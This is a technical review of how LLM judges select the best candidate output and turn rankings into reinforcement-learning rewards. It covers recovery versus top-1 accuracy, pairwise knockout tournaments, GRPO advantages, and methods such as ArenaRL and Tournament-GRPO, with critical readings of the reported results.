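Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the ranker picks the best candidate. Every other pick counts as equally wrong, however close it is to the best. Suppose trusted labels score letter B at 80, D at 76, A at 60 and C at 24. Picking D counts as a failure just as picking C does, though the tenant would hardly notice the difference between B and D.

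Recovery takes the size of the error into account. It is the gain over a random choice, as a share of the gain a perfect selector would make:

recovery = (Q_ranker − Q_random) / (Q_perfect − Q_random)

Each Q is the average quality of the chosen candidates over all prompts. In the example, a random pick scores 60 on average and the best letter scores 80. Picking D gains 16 of the 20 points between them, or 80%. Picking C loses 36 points relative to a random pick, or −180%.

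Under simple assumptions, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, as Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, points out. Measure each candidate's quality q and score s in standard deviations from the average for its prompt, and assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

q = ρs + e

where e averages zero and is independent of s. The ranker picks the candidate with the highest s. That choice carries no information about e, so the expected quality of the pick is ρ times the expected highest score. For n candidates, the expected highest score is mₙ, the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A perfect selector picks the highest q instead. Since q has the same distribution as s, the perfect selector's expected gain is mₙ. Recovery is therefore ρmₙ / mₙ = ρ.

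With four candidates, m₄ is 1.03, so a ranker with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 gains 0.27 × 1.03, or about 0.28 standard deviations. If the letters average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, this ranker's pick averages 62.8 points and the best letter averages 70.3. The ranker scores its pick 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on average, so most of the pick's apparent lead is due to the ranker's error.

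In this model, mₙ grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Going from four candidates to sixteen raises the gain of the 0.27 ranker from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Staying at four and using a ranker with a correlation of 0.5 instead raises the gain to 0.51.

### A test on chatbot answers

Landesberg measured these quantities on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers from Meta's open Llama models. Two came from a 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. The ranker, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

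Scores and reference labels had a correlation of 0.47 across all the answers, which many developers would accept, but only 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0% (confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%), and top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for random choice. The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation was between prompts (81% for the labels and 74% for the scores). The scores reflected which prompts had drawn poor answers from all the models, which doesn't help with choosing among answers to the same prompt.

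Obviously bad answers in the test set can hide the problem further. Landesberg also had a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including these answers in the analysis raised the global correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the ranker was no better at separating the four serious candidates.

The normal model predicts a recovery of 27%, six points above the measured figure. Landesberg attributes much of the gap to ties. The ranker used only about twenty different scores and gave both candidates the same score in 67% of pairs. In about 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score, so the choice between them was left to chance. Having few available scores probably lowers recovery less than giving many candidates the same one. In a simulation in the same paper, replacing a continuous scale with twenty levels lowered recovery by less than three points. In *From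 Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found that 61% of the scores in a small public sample of related data were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling cannot separate candidates with equal scores, because their scores stay equal.

Elsewhere the model predicts recovery fairly well. Landesberg had five other models score 500 of the prompts. Their within-prompt correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, and each model's recovery was within about six points of the prediction. On 512 maths problems where the labels recorded only whether a solution was correct, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

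Results were worse in the case closest to the boiler letters. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg drew all four candidates from one model and ranked them with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The global correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the recovery figure could easily be far off, but a good global correlation again did not indicate good selection.

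### Do pairwise verdicts recover more?

Comparing answers in pairs might break many of the ties that occur when each answer is scored separately. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, letting GPT-5 choose either answer or declare a tie. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairwise verdicts were right for 78.5% of the pairs whose separate scores were tied but whose labels differed.

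This was a choice between two answers, and 500 of the pairs set a serious answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. Choosing among four gave mixed results:

| Test | Ranker in the paper | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs, best of 2 | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| 3,741 prompts, best of 4, some pairs compared | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| 100 prompts, best of 4, all six pairs compared | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
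| 40 prompts, best of 4, all six pairs compared | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The test on 3,741 prompts reused the verdicts from the 7,000 pairs, so a typical prompt had fewer than two of its six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores with both rankers and used more than twice as many tokens. These tests are small. They also used one call per pair, with the outputs in only one order, so position bias may have lowered the accuracy of pairwise judging.

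A larger doubt is which model produced the scores behind the first two rows. Landesberg (2026) takes its reference labels unchanged from an earlier data release and calls them proxies for true quality. That release appears to be the one behind *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five kinds of answer. In that study, GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, and GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, supplied the scores at temperature 0 (the setting with the least randomness). *Causal Judge Evaluation* also notes that GPT-5 did not offer temperature 0 at the time, yet the 2026 paper says its scores came from GPT-5 at temperature 0.

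If the scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, the 21.0% describes a weak ranker, which would explain why GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores in the 40-prompt test. The jump from 21.1% to 61.2% would then reflect both a change of format and a change to a far stronger model, which would also have been tested against its own labels. The published details don't show which model produced the scores, so for now the jump is weak evidence for pairwise judging. The gap between global and within-prompt correlation is better supported, because it also appeared with the five other rankers and with the maths problems.

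### Knockout tournaments

Researchers were selecting outputs by pairwise comparison as early as 2023, when Jiang, Ren and Lin released LLM-Blender, a system that combined answers from several language models. Its trained ranker, PairRanker, compared two answers at a time, and a second model merged the top-ranked answers into a new one. Later systems mostly sample all the candidates from one model, and many use a knockout tournament to avoid comparing every pair.

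In a knockout, A might meet B while C meets D, and the two winners then meet in a final. Each match eliminates one candidate, so n candidates need n − 1 matches. Comparing every pair would take six matches for four candidates and 28 for eight, while a knockout takes three and seven. The matches within a round can run at the same time, but each round has to wait for the previous one. A knockout picks a winner but doesn't produce a full ranking.

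One mistaken verdict can eliminate a good candidate. Suppose only one of eight solutions is correct and the ranker picks it in 83% of its matches. It has to win three in a row, which happens only 57% of the time if errors are independent. One remedy is to ask about each match several times and take the majority verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) combines this with a ranker that reasons in writing before each verdict. Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that such repetition can shrink the chance of failure towards zero, if the policy sometimes produces a correct solution and the ranker does better than chance. However, repetition does not remove a consistent bias.

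Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested whether different questions work better than repeated ones. In their tournaments, up to five prompts judge each match, each about one aspect of the solutions, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. Every prompt sees the match in both orders, and the candidate with more votes advances. The table shows results for eight candidates from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the ranker:

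| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess move | Best chess move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% | 1.87 |
| Scalar reward model | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 58.3% | 1.67 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts on each aspect | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% | 1.86 |
| Knockout, one general question | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% | 1.31 |
| Knockout, the same question five times | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% | 1.52 |
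| Knockout, votes on each aspect | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% | 1.98 |

AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. The last column gives a chess program's evaluation, in pawns, of the position after the chosen move. Majority voting takes the most common final answer, so it needs no ranker.

The knockout with aspects had the best score in every column. With one general question per match instead, the knockout barely beat majority voting in mathematics and scored below it on the exam. On the best chess move it scored 1.31, slightly worse than the 1.38 that GPT-5.2 averaged with a single sample. Repeating the question five times added only one to three percentage points on the four accuracy tests. This suggests that the ranker makes largely the same errors each time it judges a given match, while its errors on different aspects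 overlap less.

The gains were smaller when a stronger policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the candidates. The aspect knockout beat majority voting by 1.3 points on AIME, where voting already scored 96.7%, and by 4.3 points on HMMT, but it scored a third of a point lower on legal chess moves. It had the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations of three policies and five tasks.

GPT-5-mini is a weaker solver than GPT-5.2, the model it judged. A majority vote over GPT-5-mini's own answers scored 53.3% on AIME, but using it to rank GPT-5.2's solutions raised GPT-5.2's score from 66.0% to 82.7%. This supports the idea that judging solutions is easier than writing them, at least when the ranker has specific questions to answer.

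Unlucky pairings lowered scores only slightly. When Guan and Du reshuffled the matches five times, GPT-5.2's score on AIME stayed between 80.7% and 84.0%. They explain that most problems had several correct candidates, so when one lost early, others remained in the tournament. Letting each candidate lose twice before elimination raised the score on legal chess moves from 70.0% to 72.3%.

With eight candidates, five aspects and two orders, the comparisons take 70 calls, each containing two full solutions. Yes-or-no verdicts on the same aspects take 40 calls, each containing one solution. According to Guan and Du, the comparisons use up to about four times as many input tokens.

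*Joint Consistency* (2026) describes knockouts that match only solutions with different final answers, since a match between two solutions that agree cannot change the result. In *GenSelect* (2025), the ranker reads all the candidates in one prompt and reasons at length in writing before picking the best. If the candidates don't all fit in the model's input, they compete in a knockout where each match is between a group of candidates rather than a pair. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) compares each candidate with four random others and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts. For sixteen candidates this takes 32 comparisons, about twice as many as a knockout, but one loss doesn't eliminate a candidate.

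A good pointwise ranker can beat all of these. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader that scored each proof separately, with extensive context about the problem, selected better proofs than knockout or all-pairs comparison at every pool size tested. This result and the success of yes-or-no verdicts in the table above suggest that precise criteria matter at least as much as the choice between scores and comparisons.

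The evidence that applies to the boiler letters is mostly indirect, because Guan and Du did not test summaries or long-form writing, and only their best-move task lacked a single right answer. In one experiment that applies easily to the letters, they added a prompt that preferred the more concise solution and gave that prompt three votes. The selected AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and accuracy fell by at most three problems in any of the maths tests. An operator could add a similar vote for brevity to settle the choice between letters B and D.

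### Combining the ranking with a vote

Majority voting can't be used to choose between letters, because no two letters are the same. When candidates end in a short answer, majority voting competes strongly with ranking, and the two methods fail on different questions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, using 81,390 stored pools of eight candidates drawn from 16,278 questions in subjects such as medicine and science. The ranker ordered all eight candidates in one call. A random candidate was correct 42.5% of the time, the majority answer 63.8% and the top-ranked candidate 69.0%.

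They also combined the two. Each candidate votes for its own answer, with a weight of

wᵢ = (k − i)ᵗ

where k is the number of candidates and i is the candidate's place in the ranking. When t is 0, all votes count equally and the rule is ordinary majority voting. When t is 5 and there are eight candidates, the top-ranked candidate outweighs all the others together. Values from 2 to 4 did best, at 70.8% to 71.0%. The vote protects against a ranker that puts an odd wrong answer first, and the ranking can rescue a correct answer that most samples missed.

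Ranking was most useful when correct answers were in the minority. On questions where 12.5% to 62.5% of the policy's samples were correct, taking the top-ranked candidate beat majority voting by 7.9 points. When more than 62.5% but not all were correct, it lost by 3.2 points, because the majority was usually right and the ranker sometimes chose a different answer. The ranker's advantage fell from 13.5 points with two candidates to zero with sixteen. But when the samples came from another model with its reasoning switched off, the ranker's first choice among sixteen candidates scored 57.7%, compared with 20.3% for majority voting.

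### When selection cannot help

Using sixteen candidates per problem, Guan and Du separated the cases in which every candidate was wrong from the ranker's errors. On HMMT, GPT-5.2 produced no correct candidate for 57.0% of the problems. The tournament passed over a correct candidate for only 1.1%, so a perfect ranker would have added almost nothing. Ranking had more to gain on legal chess moves. A single sample was correct about 57% of the time, the tournament's choice 72%, and at least one of the sixteen candidates 81%, so the tournament recovered roughly 63% of the possible gain over a single sample.

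Sampling more candidates may eventually produce a good one, but the ranker then has to identify it. Ji and colleagues found that on questions the policy very rarely answered correctly, the ranker placed wrong solutions above correct ones more often than not. The scarcity of correct solutions does not fully explain this, because the ranker still did worse on questions the policy seldom got right when every pool contained exactly two correct and six wrong solutions. On such questions, the wrong solutions are probably about as convincing as the correct ones.

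Selection also gains little when the candidates are nearly the same. In the normal model the gain is ρmₙ standard deviations of quality, so halving the spread in the letters' quality halves the gain in points, however good the ranker is. Rankers also tend to tie such candidates. In the sample that Sood analysed, 12 of 14 pairs of answers from the same model with the same instructions had tied scores, compared with only 2 of 20 pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful.

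Drawing more samples from the same policy doesn't necessarily make them more varied. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* argues that candidates are often redundant because ordinary training doesn't prepare a policy to write several attempts for later comparison. Its method, ParaGator, trains the policy with a reward that depends on whether at least one attempt in a group succeeds. Repeating the first attempt can't increase that reward, but a different approach might succeed where the first failed.

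## Turning a ranking into a training reward

To train the policy, an optimiser needs a number for each candidate, but a ranker produces verdicts or an order. Developers can collect verdicts in advance and train on them as a fixed dataset. Alternatively, the ranker can judge new candidates during training, and the training program can compute rewards from those verdicts.

### Collecting preference pairs in advance

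RLAIF began with the first approach, when Bai and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on a language model's judgments. The language model judges each pair only once, and the scalar model then takes little compute to run.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. For a preferred candidate y₊ and a rejected candidate y₋, it adjusts the policy to minimise

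log(1 + e^(−βd)), with d = log[π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − log[π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and β controls how far the policy may move from that copy. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β log(π/π₀) in place of a candidate's quality. If the pair is boiler letters B and C, training makes B more probable relative to C than it was at the start.

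*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes DPO as stable and computationally efficient, but notes that its pairs stay fixed as the policy changes. For example, once the policy has stopped producing threats to sue, it learns little from a pair in which letter C is the rejected output.

Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the pairs up to date. A model writes candidates, scores them, and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO, then the updated model repeats the process. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* tests a version with reinforcement learning, in which the small model Qwen3-1.7B scores its own solutions. Its average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, measured against known answers rather than its own scores, rose from 35.2% to 38.8%.

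### Rewards within a group

In the second approach, the policy writes a group of candidates for each prompt, the ranker judges them, and the optimiser updates the policy before the next group. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. It replaces the factor r − b in the update from the first section with a group-relative advantage:

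Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

The reward of candidate i is rᵢ, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Older algorithms trained a separate model to estimate a prompt's expected reward, whereas GRPO uses μ.

With the earlier rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for letters B, D, A and C, the standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding ten points to every reward, or doubling them all, would leave these advantages unchanged. The ranker therefore only has to place letter B correctly among the other three, without measuring how good it is in absolute terms.

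### Why scores fail late in training

A ranker that scores candidates one at a time can also supply rewards for GRPO. This works less well as training goes on, because the policy's candidates become more alike. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scores in a group then fall into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and calls this discriminative collapse.

Suppose the four letters score 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.85. Subtracting their mean, 0.84, and dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.012, gives advantages of −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 would give the same advantages, although the gaps between them are ten times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies small differences, whether they are real or accidental.

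If each score is the candidate's quality plus an independent error, the share of the variance in the advantages that comes from error is

σₑ² / (σ_q² + σₑ²)

where σ_q is the spread of quality within the group and σₑ is the spread of the errors. As the candidates become more alike, σ_q shrinks and the share approaches 1, while the advantages keep a standard deviation of 1. In a group from one training run, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated scores for the same candidate varied about as much as scores for different candidates. Most of the apparent differences in that group may have been noise.

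An obvious remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, among other changes. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this variant on policies that write research reports. The ranker either gave each report one overall score or scored it on each item of a rubric. With overall scores, Dr. GRPO scored 36.0 after one pass through the training data and 37.4 after two, compared with 38.6 and 32.1 for ordinary GRPO. With rubric scores, it scored 37.0 and 37.5, compared with 42.8 and 41.2. Dr. GRPO did better in only one of the four comparisons, perhaps because without the division real differences also count for less as they shrink.

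Scores can also tie, and if all the candidates in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) measures how often this information is lost by comparing two judge models against the known reward of a simulated environment. The stronger judge gave tied scores to half of the pairs, and it scored a large share of the items either 0 or 9. When it ranked the items in groups instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied. This judge ranked more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately, so a better model doesn't necessarily give more useful scores.

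Using the ranker's probabilities instead of its written scores doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a pointwise ranker that reasons in writing before its verdict. The probability it then gave to a positive label was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%. By the time the ranker writes the label, its reasoning has usually settled the answer, so two good letters both get a probability close to 1.

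### From verdicts to numbers

The most direct way to turn comparisons into rewards is to count wins within the group. Wang and colleagues multiply the number of wins by a constant. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the average win rate, which is the number of wins divided by N − 1 for a group of N candidates. ArenaRL first produces a complete ranking and then converts each rank to a reward:

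rᵢ = 1 − rankᵢ / (N − 1)

The best candidate has rank 0 and the worst has rank N − 1. With eight candidates, the rewards fall from 1 to 0 in steps of 1/7. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.327, which gives these advantages:

| Place | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 2nd | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 3rd | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 4th | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 5th | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 6th | 0.29 | −0.65 |
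| 7th | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 8th | 0.00 | −1.53 |

Win counts, win rates and ranks all give these same advantages if the verdicts contain no ties or cycles. The best candidate then has seven wins, the next six, and so on, and standardising removes any difference in scale.

Wang and colleagues want a reward to reflect the size of quality differences as well as their order, and argue that win counts do both. Win counts reflect size only if the ranker sometimes gives tied or contradictory verdicts on close pairs. A consistent ranker produces seven wins, six wins and so on down to none, whether the best letter is far ahead or only slightly better than the rest.

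Comparing candidates with a fixed set of responses avoids this. In anchor-guided ranking, a frozen reference policy writes several responses to each prompt before training, and a candidate's reward is the number of these anchors it beats. Two letters of similar quality will beat nearly the same anchors, while a much better letter will beat many more. Wang and colleagues also argue that fixed anchors give the policy a stable target, because anchors from the current policy would improve along with it. However, the policy may eventually beat all the anchors, in which case every candidate would get the same reward and the advantages would be zero.

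A method that uses less compute picks one candidate at random as a pivot and compares every other candidate in the group with it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* does this in both orders, using a ranker that scores both texts in each comparison. Comparisons with a single pivot show little about how two other candidates compare with each other, especially if the pivot is very good or very bad.

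When the reward comes only from comparisons within the group, its average doesn't measure progress, because the average win rate is one half whether the policy writes bad letters or excellent ones. Yang and colleagues therefore used the training rewards only to check that the reward calculation was working normally, and measured progress on a separate benchmark.

### Five tournament designs

ArenaRL, which researchers at Alibaba published in January 2026, trains agents that use search tools to plan trips or write research reports. Its ranker reads the agents' reasoning and tool calls as well as their final answers. In each comparison, it scores both candidates, then scores them again with their positions swapped, and the program adds the two sets of scores.

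Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of arranging these comparisons, including the four below. A round robin compares every pair of candidates. Anchor-based ranking compares each candidate with one that the policy wrote at temperature 0. A Swiss tournament runs for a fixed number of rounds, each pairing candidates with the same record. In double elimination, a candidate drops out after its second loss.

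The fifth design, seeded single elimination, combines anchor-based ranking with a knockout. Comparisons with the temperature-0 candidate produce a provisional order. The knockout then pairs the top seed with the bottom seed, the second with the second-last, and so on, so two strong candidates are less likely to meet early. A candidate's final place depends on how far it gets, and average scores break ties between candidates that lose in the same round. Guan and Du found that unlucky pairings had little effect on selection, but training uses every place in the ranking, so a good candidate that loses early distorts the update.

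The policy was Qwen3-8B, an open model, and the ranker was Qwen3-Max, a larger model from the same developer. On Open-Travel, a set of 250 planning requests, two judge models compared the policy's output with plans from commercial models. These are the average win rates after training with eight candidates per group:

| Design | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
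| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random pairings | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination scored within half a point of the round robin while using half as many comparisons. With 250 requests, though, a win rate near 33% has a margin of error of about six points, so the test is too small to rank the best designs. All five designs did much better than the policy before reinforcement learning.

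Zhang and colleagues then trained with sixteen candidates per group, and the win rate rose to 41.8%, compared with 20.8% for groups of two. A larger group is more likely to contain an unusually good plan for the policy to learn from, but the policy has to generate more candidates for every update.

GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. This comparison favours ArenaRL, because the pointwise ranker received only the final answers, while ArenaRL's ranker and the judges in the final test also received the reasoning and tool calls. The 25-point gap therefore reflects both the comparison of candidates and the extra information given to the ranker.

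The policy trained with pointwise GRPO finished only 17% of its research reports, down from 32% before reinforcement learning, because many attempts ran out of context. The policy trained with ArenaRL finished 99%. Among finished reports, ArenaRL's won 64.3% of comparisons with the baseline, and pointwise GRPO's won 25.2%. ArenaRL also averaged 80.3 on three writing benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for pointwise GRPO.

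### Counting wins and adding anchors

Wang and colleagues introduced Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) in August 2026. They trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human preferences. The generative models were clearly better at picking the preferred answer, but they had little advantage under the baseline reward, which is the model's probability that a candidate beats a single reference answer from the current policy.

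RRC replaces the probability with a count of wins, either within the group or against anchors. The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B with eight candidates and eight anchors per prompt. In the best runs, the ranker judged each pair eight times and the majority verdict counted. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval2, a test of 805 chatbot requests, along with the number of times the reward model has to run for each prompt:

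| Reward | Reward-model calls | Training time | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 8.2 hours | 33.2% |
| Probability of beating a reference | 8 | 10.5 hours | 35.8% |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 13.2 hours | 38.7% |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 10.6 hours | 39.4% |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 hours | 40.0% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 hours | 41.3% |

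Replacing the probability with wins against anchors accounts for 3.6 points of the 5.5-point difference between 35.8% and 41.3%, and voting accounts for the other 1.9. When Wang and colleagues counted wins without the step that repairs cycles, the win rate fell by 1.9 points with this reward model and by 0.6 points with a smaller one.

Counting wins among m candidates takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, which is quadratic in m. The paper gives this formula but wrongly describes the number of comparisons as on the order of m log m. The difference is small for eight candidates but large for sixty-four, where the formula gives 2,016 comparisons and m log₂ m gives 384.

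Comparing m candidates with n anchors takes mn calls, while counting wins within the group takes m(m − 1)/2. Anchors therefore need fewer calls only if n is less than (m − 1)/2, which for eight candidates means three anchors or fewer. The experiments used eight anchors, so the method that Wang and colleagues present as more scalable needed more than twice as many calls.

Training with anchors was nevertheless faster than counting wins within the group. Wang and colleagues attribute this to generating the anchors beforehand, but doing so doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Another possible reason is that a program can compare a candidate with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it, whereas a comparison within the group has to wait until both candidates are finished.

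More computation alone doesn't explain the gains. In a test with the smaller reward model, Wang and colleagues gave the probability baseline as many calls as RRC. The baseline scored 32.8% when it took the majority verdict and 30.1% when it averaged the probabilities. RRC scored 36.4% using wins within the group and 35.8% using wins against anchors. Comparing a candidate with several different responses apparently gives more information than comparing it repeatedly with one reference.

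Adding votes or anchors improved the results, but by less each time. Eight or sixteen anchors gave most of the benefit, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a large set contains many similar responses, so extra comparisons add little.

### Repeated tournaments

Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of reward formats. In their tests on research reports, they varied little except how they converted the ranker's judgments into rewards. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, the ranker was Qwen2.5-72B, and each prompt had eight candidates and its own rubric.

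Tournament-GRPO runs a knockout several times with new random pairings and gives a candidate one point for each win. In a single knockout with eight candidates, the winner gets three points, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each, and the other four nothing. Standardising these scores gives the winner an advantage of 2.02 and the runner-up 1.07. The four first-round losers all get −0.83, even if one of them was the second-best candidate and was paired with the best. Repeating the knockout makes a candidate less likely to score low just because of an unlucky pairing.

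In a second version, the ranker reads four candidates at a time and chooses two to advance. These are the scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, after each pass through the training data:

| Reward | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Best pointwise method | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout in pairs, once | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Knockout in pairs, twice | 51.0 | 53.0 |
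| Knockout in pairs, three times | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Knockout in pairs, four times | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Knockout in pairs, eight times | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| Groups of four, once | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| Groups of four, twice | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Groups of four, three times | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Groups of four, four times | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| Groups of four, eight times | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Yang and colleagues report a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline. This figure compares the best tournament with all pairs after the second pass, but GDPO, a pointwise method, scored slightly higher than all pairs, and the lead over GDPO is 4.38 points. GDPO standardises the scores for each part of the reward separately before combining them, so a part on which the candidates differ widely doesn't outweigh the others.

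Choosing the best of ten tournament settings also makes the method look better than it is. The ten settings averaged 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, about a point more than comparing all pairs both times. Each result comes from a single training run, and the scores don't improve steadily with more repeats. Three knockouts in pairs gave the best score after the first pass and one of the worst after the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, but chance differences between runs could produce the same pattern.

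The evidence that tournaments save time is stronger. Comparing all pairs took 28 calls per prompt and 88.6 hours of training, while three pairwise knockout tournaments took 21 calls and 67.8 hours. Pointwise training took 11.5 hours on average. A single knockout uses fewer calls than scoring eight candidates one by one, but training with it took 59.7 hours, probably in part because each call contains at least two long reports and each round must wait for the previous one.

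### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise rewards

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares all three formats on open-ended requests, with Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and ranker. In the listwise version, the ranker sees three candidates at a time. The paper lists n(n − 1)/2 judgments for the pairwise version, but the ranker judges each pair in both orders, so the total is n(n − 1). With eight candidates per prompt, that is 56 judgments instead of 28.

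| Reward | Judgments per prompt | AlpacaEval2 | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pairwise with pivot | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All groups of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

The last two columns are parts of a second test, ArenaHard. On its hard prompts, the pointwise reward made the policy slightly worse, while the rewards from all pairs and from groups of three improved it by more than the reported margins of error. On creative writing, the margins for the pointwise and pairwise rewards overlap. The pivot did little better than pointwise scoring, so most of the benefit of pairwise comparison in this test required the full set of pairs.

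### Noise keeps its full weight

GRPO still magnifies noise when ranks replace scores. Suppose the policy writes eight boiler letters of equal quality, and a ranker that must choose a winner for every pair puts them in an arbitrary order. The first letter gets an advantage of 1.53 and the last −1.53, just as they would if the letters ranged from excellent to useless. Standardised scores have the same problem, because they too have a standard deviation of 1. Ranks can be worse, since a pointwise ranker might give all eight letters the same score and leave the policy unchanged.

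The within-prompt correlation ρ from the discussion of selection also measures the useful part of the reward. Multiplying each candidate's advantage by its true quality, measured from the group's average, and averaging over the group gives

(1/N) Σ Aᵢ(qᵢ − q̄) = ρσ_q

where σ_q is again the spread of quality within the group. Changing the reward format can raise ρ, but it can't raise σ_q for a given group. Any advantage of ranks over standardised scores must therefore come mainly from better judgments of which candidate is better. This is plausible, since a ranker that sees two letters together can notice that one omits the date. If the ranker is no more accurate when comparing than when scoring, converting its output to ranks gains little.

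Allowing ties reduces the problem. Guan and Du let their ranker return a tie, because forcing it to choose between equally good or equally bad candidates adds noise. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) applies this idea to training. Its ranker sorts candidates with correct final answers into tiers, and each candidate counts as beating those in lower tiers and tying with the others in its own. If A is in the top tier, B and C share the next and D is last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The method then subtracts the group's mean, so if all the candidates tie, this part of every candidate's reward is zero.

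Ties don't help as much if the program then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 27 of the 28 pairs among eight letters tie and one letter beats another. Counting a tie as half a win, the winner has 4 points, the loser has 3, and the other six letters have 3.5. The standard deviation is 0.25, so the winner's advantage is 2 and the loser's is −2. One verdict, which may be wrong, then affects these two letters more than a complete ranking would affect its first and last. A minimum for the standard deviation would limit this.

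### Checks on the results

Language models judged most of these tests. In the ArenaRL experiments on travel and research, Qwen3-Max ranked the candidates during training and was also one of the two final judges. A policy that had learned to match Qwen3-Max's preferences would score well with that judge even if people saw no improvement.

Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human evaluations on both tasks and found 73.9% agreement. They take this as a sign that the gains don't simply come from overfitting to the ranker. It is useful support, but it doesn't show whether the judges' errors, in the remaining cases (roughly a quarter), favoured ArenaRL. They also report better results on business data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, where a core measure for open-ended planning rose from 69% to 80%. These figures compare ArenaRL with an earlier baseline, so they don't separate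 the effect of ranking from that of further training.

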